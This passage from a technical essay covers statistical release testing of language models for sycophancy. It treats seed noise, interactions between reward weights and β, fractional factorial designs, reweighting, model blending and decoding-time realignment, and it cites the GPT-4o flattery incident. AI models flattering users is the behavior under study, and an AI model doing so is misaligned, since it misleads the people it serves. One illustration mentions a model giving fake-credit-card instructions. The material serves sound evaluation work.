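The formula assumes independent responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.3, 3,800 responses spread over 380 prompts give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Using the same prompts for both variants recovers part of the lost precision, because an unusual prompt then affects both rates.

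Using more prompts reduces the noise in the test but not the seed noise. Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the developer trains one model per variant. The difference between two models' flattery rates then has a standard error of about 2.9 points with 3,800 responses from each model, and 2.8 points with a million from each. To detect a true difference of 2 points, the developer would need about 17 training runs per variant. Detecting a difference of 14 points would take about three runs per variant.

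Estimating the seed noise also takes several runs. If five runs of the current recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.2 to 5.7. With ten runs, it narrows to 1.4 to 3.7. The developer can save runs by training each of eight variants with two seeds and pooling the differences between the two seeds, which gives about the same precision as nine runs of a single recipe. Pooling assumes that seed noise is similar at every setting. This may be wrong near a threshold, where noise should be largest.

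Detecting rare behavior requires far larger tests. If a developer sees no cases in 3,000 independent responses, the true rate could still be close to 0.1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence range. At that rate, a product that generates 100 million responses a day would show the behavior in 100,000 of them. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million responses with no cases.

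### An interaction that separate tests miss

Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its responses. Raising the weight on a warmth reward increases the rate to 11%, and lowering β instead increases it to 12%. If the two changes didn't interact, making both should give 13%, whether we add their effects or multiply their effects on the odds. But a model trained with both changes flatters the user in 24% of its responses, so the interaction adds 11 percentage points.

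If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, running each of the four recipes (neither change, either one alone, or both) once gives an estimate of the interaction with a standard error of 4 points. Running each recipe three times reduces the standard error to 2.3 points.

Statisticians have long criticized one-at-a-time testing for missing such combinations. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) makes a geometric argument against it, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates that argument with a cube. Each side of the cube represents the range of one setting, with the current recipe at the center. Moving one setting at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several settings change at once. All the tested points therefore lie within a ball that just fits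 inside the cube. The ball fills about half the cube's volume with three settings, 16% with five, and only 0.25% with ten.

Behavior may not differ in the unexplored volume. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that one-at-a-time tests are enough if the settings' effects simply add up. But in their review of 280 highly cited papers from many fields, about a third used one-at-a-time methods for sensitivity analysis, while fewer than a tenth had clearly linear models.

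In language models, a new seed can change the result, so changing one setting at a time doesn't guarantee that any difference comes from that setting, which is one reason modelers like the method. They also like it because changing many settings together is more likely to crash the model, but in a release test such a crash is useful information.

A developer who, like OpenAI, tests changes separately before combining them can look for interactions without training more models. The developer can forecast the combined model's rate by multiplying the separate effects on the odds. If the measured rate is far from that forecast, some of the changes probably interact. Finding out which ones requires training more models, such as versions of the combined model that each leave out one change.

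### Choosing which combinations to train

A full factorial design trains models with every combination of settings, which takes $2^5 = 32$ recipes for five settings with two values each. A fractional factorial design trains only a carefully chosen subset. The table compares the options, assuming seed noise of 2 points and one seed per recipe. The standard errors are for the difference in results between a setting's two values.

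| Design for five settings | Recipes | Runs with three seeds | Standard error | Interactions between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, two values around a baseline | 11 | 33 | 2.8 points | Not tested |
| Quarter fraction | 8 | 24 | 1.4 points | Mixed with effects of single settings |
| Half fraction | 16 | 48 | 1.0 point | Measurable if three-way interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 32 | 96 | 0.7 points | Measurable |

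The quarter fraction uses fewer runs than one-at-a-time testing, but its estimates have half the standard error. Each estimate uses all eight recipes, comparing the four where a setting has one value with the four where it has the other, while one-at-a-time testing compares only two recipes for each setting.

However, testing only a fraction of the combinations can make an interaction between settings look like the effect of another setting. Suppose the developer considers changes to the warmth weight, β, the safety weight, the length weight and the correctness weight. In the hypothetical results below, only the warmth weight and β affect flattery, and the flattery rates are the same as before.

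| Warmth | β | Safety | Length | Correctness | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | Changed | Changed | 10% |
| Changed | – | – | – | – | 11% |
| – | Changed | – | – | Changed | 12% |
| Changed | Changed | – | Changed | – | 24% |
| – | – | Changed | Changed | – | 10% |
| Changed | – | Changed | – | Changed | 11% |
| – | Changed | Changed | – | – | 12% |
| Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | 24% |

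The length weight has no effect here, but it seems to raise flattery by 5.5 points. Flattery averages 17% in the four recipes with a changed length weight and 11.5% in the other four, because the design changes the length weight exactly when the warmth weight and β are both changed or both unchanged.

Training the eight opposite recipes would expose the mistake. Each one changes only the settings that its original recipe left alone. In this second set, the length weight seems to lower flattery by 5.5 points, so its average effect across all 16 recipes is zero. The second set also includes the unchanged current recipe, which the first set lacks.

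*Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, part of NIST's statistics handbook, classifies designs by which effects they mix together. The quarter fraction has resolution III, so it mixes the effects of single settings with interactions between pairs of settings. Resolution IV separates single settings from pairs but mixes some pairs with other pairs. Resolution V also separates pairs from each other, mixing them only with interactions among three or more settings.

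For eight settings, a resolution IV design takes 16 recipes and a resolution V design takes 64, compared with 256 for the full factorial. When there are many settings, NIST recommends starting with a low-resolution design to find the few that matter most. That approach assumes interactions are much smaller than the effects of single settings, which is risky here because OpenAI suspects an interaction caused the GPT-4o incident. For five settings, a half fraction is therefore a better choice if the developer has the budget for it.

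### Reweighting existing samples

Before training any variants, a developer can estimate the effect of a small change from responses the model has already written. The developer scores each response under the old and new rewards and calculates the difference, $\Delta_k$. If the current policy is the optimum for the old reward, the new rate of a behavior is

$$G_{\text{new}}\approx\frac{\sum_k g_k\,e^{\Delta_k/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k/\beta}}$$

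where $g_k$ is 1 if response $k$ shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues use the same exponential weighting to derive the exact change in a behavior between a reference model and its optimal policy. Unlike the covariance formula for small changes, it doesn't assume that the effect follows a straight line.

In the flattery example, raising the approval weight from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the reward of each flattering response. With 1,000 responses, 100 of them flattering, each flattering response gets a weight of 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. The estimated share of flattering responses is then 23% at β = 0.1 and 94% at β = 0.02, which matches the exact solution.

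The estimate becomes less reliable when a few responses carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give similar precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k e^{\Delta_k/\beta}\big)^2}{\sum_k e^{2\Delta_k/\beta}}$$

In the flattery example, the effective sample size falls to 84% of the sample at β = 0.1 and 11% at β = 0.02. A small effective sample means the estimate may be inaccurate, but here it stays accurate at β = 0.02 because all flattering responses have the same weight.

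A large effective sample size can also be misleading. In the earlier reversal example, unusually high-scoring flattery made up only 1% of the reference model's responses but raised the flattery rate to 82% at β = 0.05. A sample of 100 reference responses has a 37% chance of containing none of it. If such a sample contains ten ordinary flattering responses, reweighting estimates a flattery rate of 1.5% instead of 82%, even though the effective sample size is 93%.

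Reweighting also assumes that training reaches the optimum. With the approval weight at 0.6 and β at 0.02, it predicts 94% flattery, but a short training run in the earlier example reached only 22%. It can't account for seed noise or for changes that spread from one prompt to another through shared parameters. A developer could check its accuracy on a past update by reweighting the old model's responses and comparing the prediction with the new model's behavior.

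### Interpolating between trained models

Another way to avoid retraining is to blend the parameters of models trained on different rewards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one copy of a model on each reward, starting from the same parameters, then averaged the copies in different proportions. With two rewards, two training runs produce a range of blends, whereas the usual method needs a new run for each pair of reward weights.

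Rame and colleagues tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize text, with two reward models for each task. The blends and the retrained models had similar trade-off curves. Each was scored on a measure of the gap between its curve and an ideal point, where lower is better. For news articles, the blends scored 0.367 and the retrained models 0.340. For Reddit posts, the blends scored 1.176 and the retrained models 1.186. The method relies on the copies' parameters staying close together, and starting from the same pretrained model encourages this.

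Similar trade-off curves don't guarantee that the same weights give the same behavior. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show this with a toy model that has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

With equal reward weights, the best parameters are (2, −0.6). Training on each reward alone gives (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The average reward is −2.6 at the best parameters and −3.5 at the averaged ones.

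The toy model also shows that blending can misstate sensitivity. As the weight on $r_2$ rises from 0 to 0.1, the optimal $y$ falls from 1 to 0.38, but the blended $y$ falls only to 0.8, so the blend makes behavior look about a third as sensitive as it is. Between weights of 0.5 and 0.6, the blend overstates sensitivity, because the blended $y$ falls by 0.2 and the optimal $y$ by only 0.11.

Xie and colleagues reduce this error by training each model on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward. In the toy example, blending a model trained on a 60/40 mixture with one trained on a 40/60 mixture gives (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum. In their language model experiments, this approach gave better trade-offs and followed the chosen weights more closely than earlier blending methods. To test sensitivity, a developer could train models at the two ends of the planned range and blend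 between them.

Blending can still hide a threshold, because the parameters change continuously along the path between two models even if retrained models would jump from one behavior to another. A smooth set of blends is therefore weak evidence that retrained models would change smoothly. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) adds that the blend can do poorly on every objective if the separately trained models differ too much.

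### Changing β without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, estimate how a model would behave at a different β by combining its predictions with those of the reference model. At each step, both models assign a score, or logit, to every possible next token. The method combines the two sets of logits as

$$h=\lambda\,h_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

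and turns the result into probabilities. If training used a coefficient of β, the combination approximates a model trained with β/λ. With β = 0.1, for example, λ = 2 approximates β = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 approximates β = 0.2.

The same formula would be exact for whole responses if training reached its optimum. Applying it token by token introduces an error because it leaves out how an early token affects the rewards available later. Suppose half the reference model's responses open with praise, and a tenth of those flatter the user, so 5% are flattering. Training multiplies the odds of flattery over any other response by 10, which raises the rate to 34%. Halving β would multiply the original odds by 100 and raise the rate to 84%. The token-by-token method gives only 72%, because it underestimates how often responses would open with praise.

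Liu and colleagues compared the method with retraining for summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1 and used it to approximate models trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained models at those values. A language model judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. The approximations and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at the lowest β, and both produced better summaries at a β below 0.1.

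This comparison measured average quality, not rare or unwanted behavior. In one illustration with a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the reference model responded to a request for help making a fake credit card with instructions, while the trained model responded with a warning. At λ = 1/6, the response expressed disapproval of crime but still gave a general overview. This suggests the method could help locate where refusals begin, but Liu and colleagues had no retrained model to compare it with on that prompt.

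At very high values of λ, the text began to lose coherence. In another test, the model copied its source word for word instead of rewriting it. The method also can't approximate β = 0, which would require an infinite λ, so it can't show what happens when a developer removes the penalty, the change that mattered in UK AISI's experiments on reasoning.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those values. A developer could also use it to find values where behavior changes steeply.

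The approach extends to several rewards. If separate models are each trained on one reward at the same β, their logits can be combined to approximate a model trained on the weighted mixture. Each model's difference from the reference logits is multiplied by its reward's weight, and the results are added to the reference logits. The error from working token by token remains, and each extra reward adds another model to run.

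### Trials on smaller models

A developer can also run the full set of combinations on a smaller model. Because this actually trains the model on each combination, it can reveal instability and seed noise that reweighting would miss. Smaller models can also take far less compute. Adkins and colleagues completed 4.3 million training runs on simulated robots in about 4.5 GPU-years, while Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 GPU-years, on different hardware for a single language model run.

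However, a small model's sensitivity may not match a large one's, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* and Khatri and colleagues showed. Testing two small models of different sizes is therefore more useful than testing one. If a 20% change in a weight has about the same effect on the odds of flattery in both, the developer has some reason to expect a similar effect at full size. If the effects differ, extrapolating is unsafe. In either case, the full-size tests should include the current recipe, the planned release and the combination of settings that looked worst in the small trials.

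### Slopes, worst cases and a release rule

A test report should show how much a realistic change in each setting affects each behavior, with an interval that accounts for seed noise. For example, a 20% increase in the warmth weight might raise flattery by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 4. Including the change in odds makes it easier to compare behaviors that start at different rates.

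An average effect can hide an interaction between two settings. In the four-recipe example, changing the warmth weight raises flattery by 6.5 points on average, but by 1 point at the old β and 12 points at the new one. The report should give the effect at each β.

Saltelli and colleagues favor measures that divide the total variation in a result among its causes. In this example, the warmth weight accounts for 33% of the variation in flattery, β for 44% and their interaction for 23%. These shares help identify which setting to investigate, but they depend on the chosen ranges and don't show whether any recipe exceeds a safe limit.

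The worst result needs a second check because it is partly due to chance. If 32 recipes have the same true flattery rate and seed noise is 2 points, the highest measured rate is typically about 4 points above the average. Training that recipe again with new seeds shows whether the problem is real. The report should also include failed runs. Adkins and colleagues ignored combinations that diverged more than 10% of the time and averaged only the successful runs of the rest. That makes sense for comparing algorithms, but in a release test it would hide part of the risk.

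Adkins and colleagues also propose a measure that could help with a different problem, whether settings chosen for one model will work for another. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the normalized score of settings $h$ on task $e$, and $E$ is the set of tasks. The first term is the average score when researchers choose the best settings for each task separately. The second is the best average score from a single choice of settings for all tasks.

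The same formula works if $E$ is a set of models. Suppose one release scores 0.9 at β = 0.1 and 0.6 at β = 0.05, while the next scores 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.9 at β = 0.05. Choosing the best β for each gives an average of 0.9, but the best shared β gives only 0.75, so Φ is 0.15. Scores can still change sharply with β when Φ is low. If both releases score well only at exactly β = 0.1, Φ is zero even though a slight change to β would make either one score badly.

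Adkins and colleagues trained each combination of settings 200 times on each of five simulated robots. Several ways of normalizing the advantage improved PPO's best performance but also made it more sensitive, so improving a recipe's score can make its settings harder to reuse. They also counted how many of the four settings needed separate tuning for each robot to reach 95% of the best performance. For some versions of PPO, performance leveled off after tuning three. A developer could use a similar count to decide which settings to recheck for each new model.

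The release rule should assess the finished model separately from its training recipe. If the model passes large enough tests, the recipe's sensitivity doesn't change how that model behaves on what the tests cover. But it does affect whether the next training run will produce a model that behaves the same way.

Suppose a developer sets a 15% limit on flattery, and a model passes only if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below that limit. A model that flatters users in 12% of 3,800 independent responses would pass, because the upper end of its interval is about 13%. The recipe could still be fragile. If the recipe's average flattery rate across runs is 12% and seed noise is 2 points, about one new run in 15 would exceed 15%. In the interaction example, each change passes alone, but the combination fails at 24%.

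If any confirmed variant in the tested range exceeds the limit, the developer could move the settings further from that variant or require a full set of tests every time they change. If the recipe passes throughout the range, the developer could do fewer new training runs before a small adjustment. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o incident that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch," so the finished model would still need testing each time.

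The developer should fix the limits and ranges before seeing any results. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modelers may narrow the ranges of their inputs to get a more convenient answer, and a developer under pressure to ship could do the same. The release rule should also let qualitative concerns stop a launch, as OpenAI has promised to do, because numerical limits cover only the behaviors someone chose to measure.
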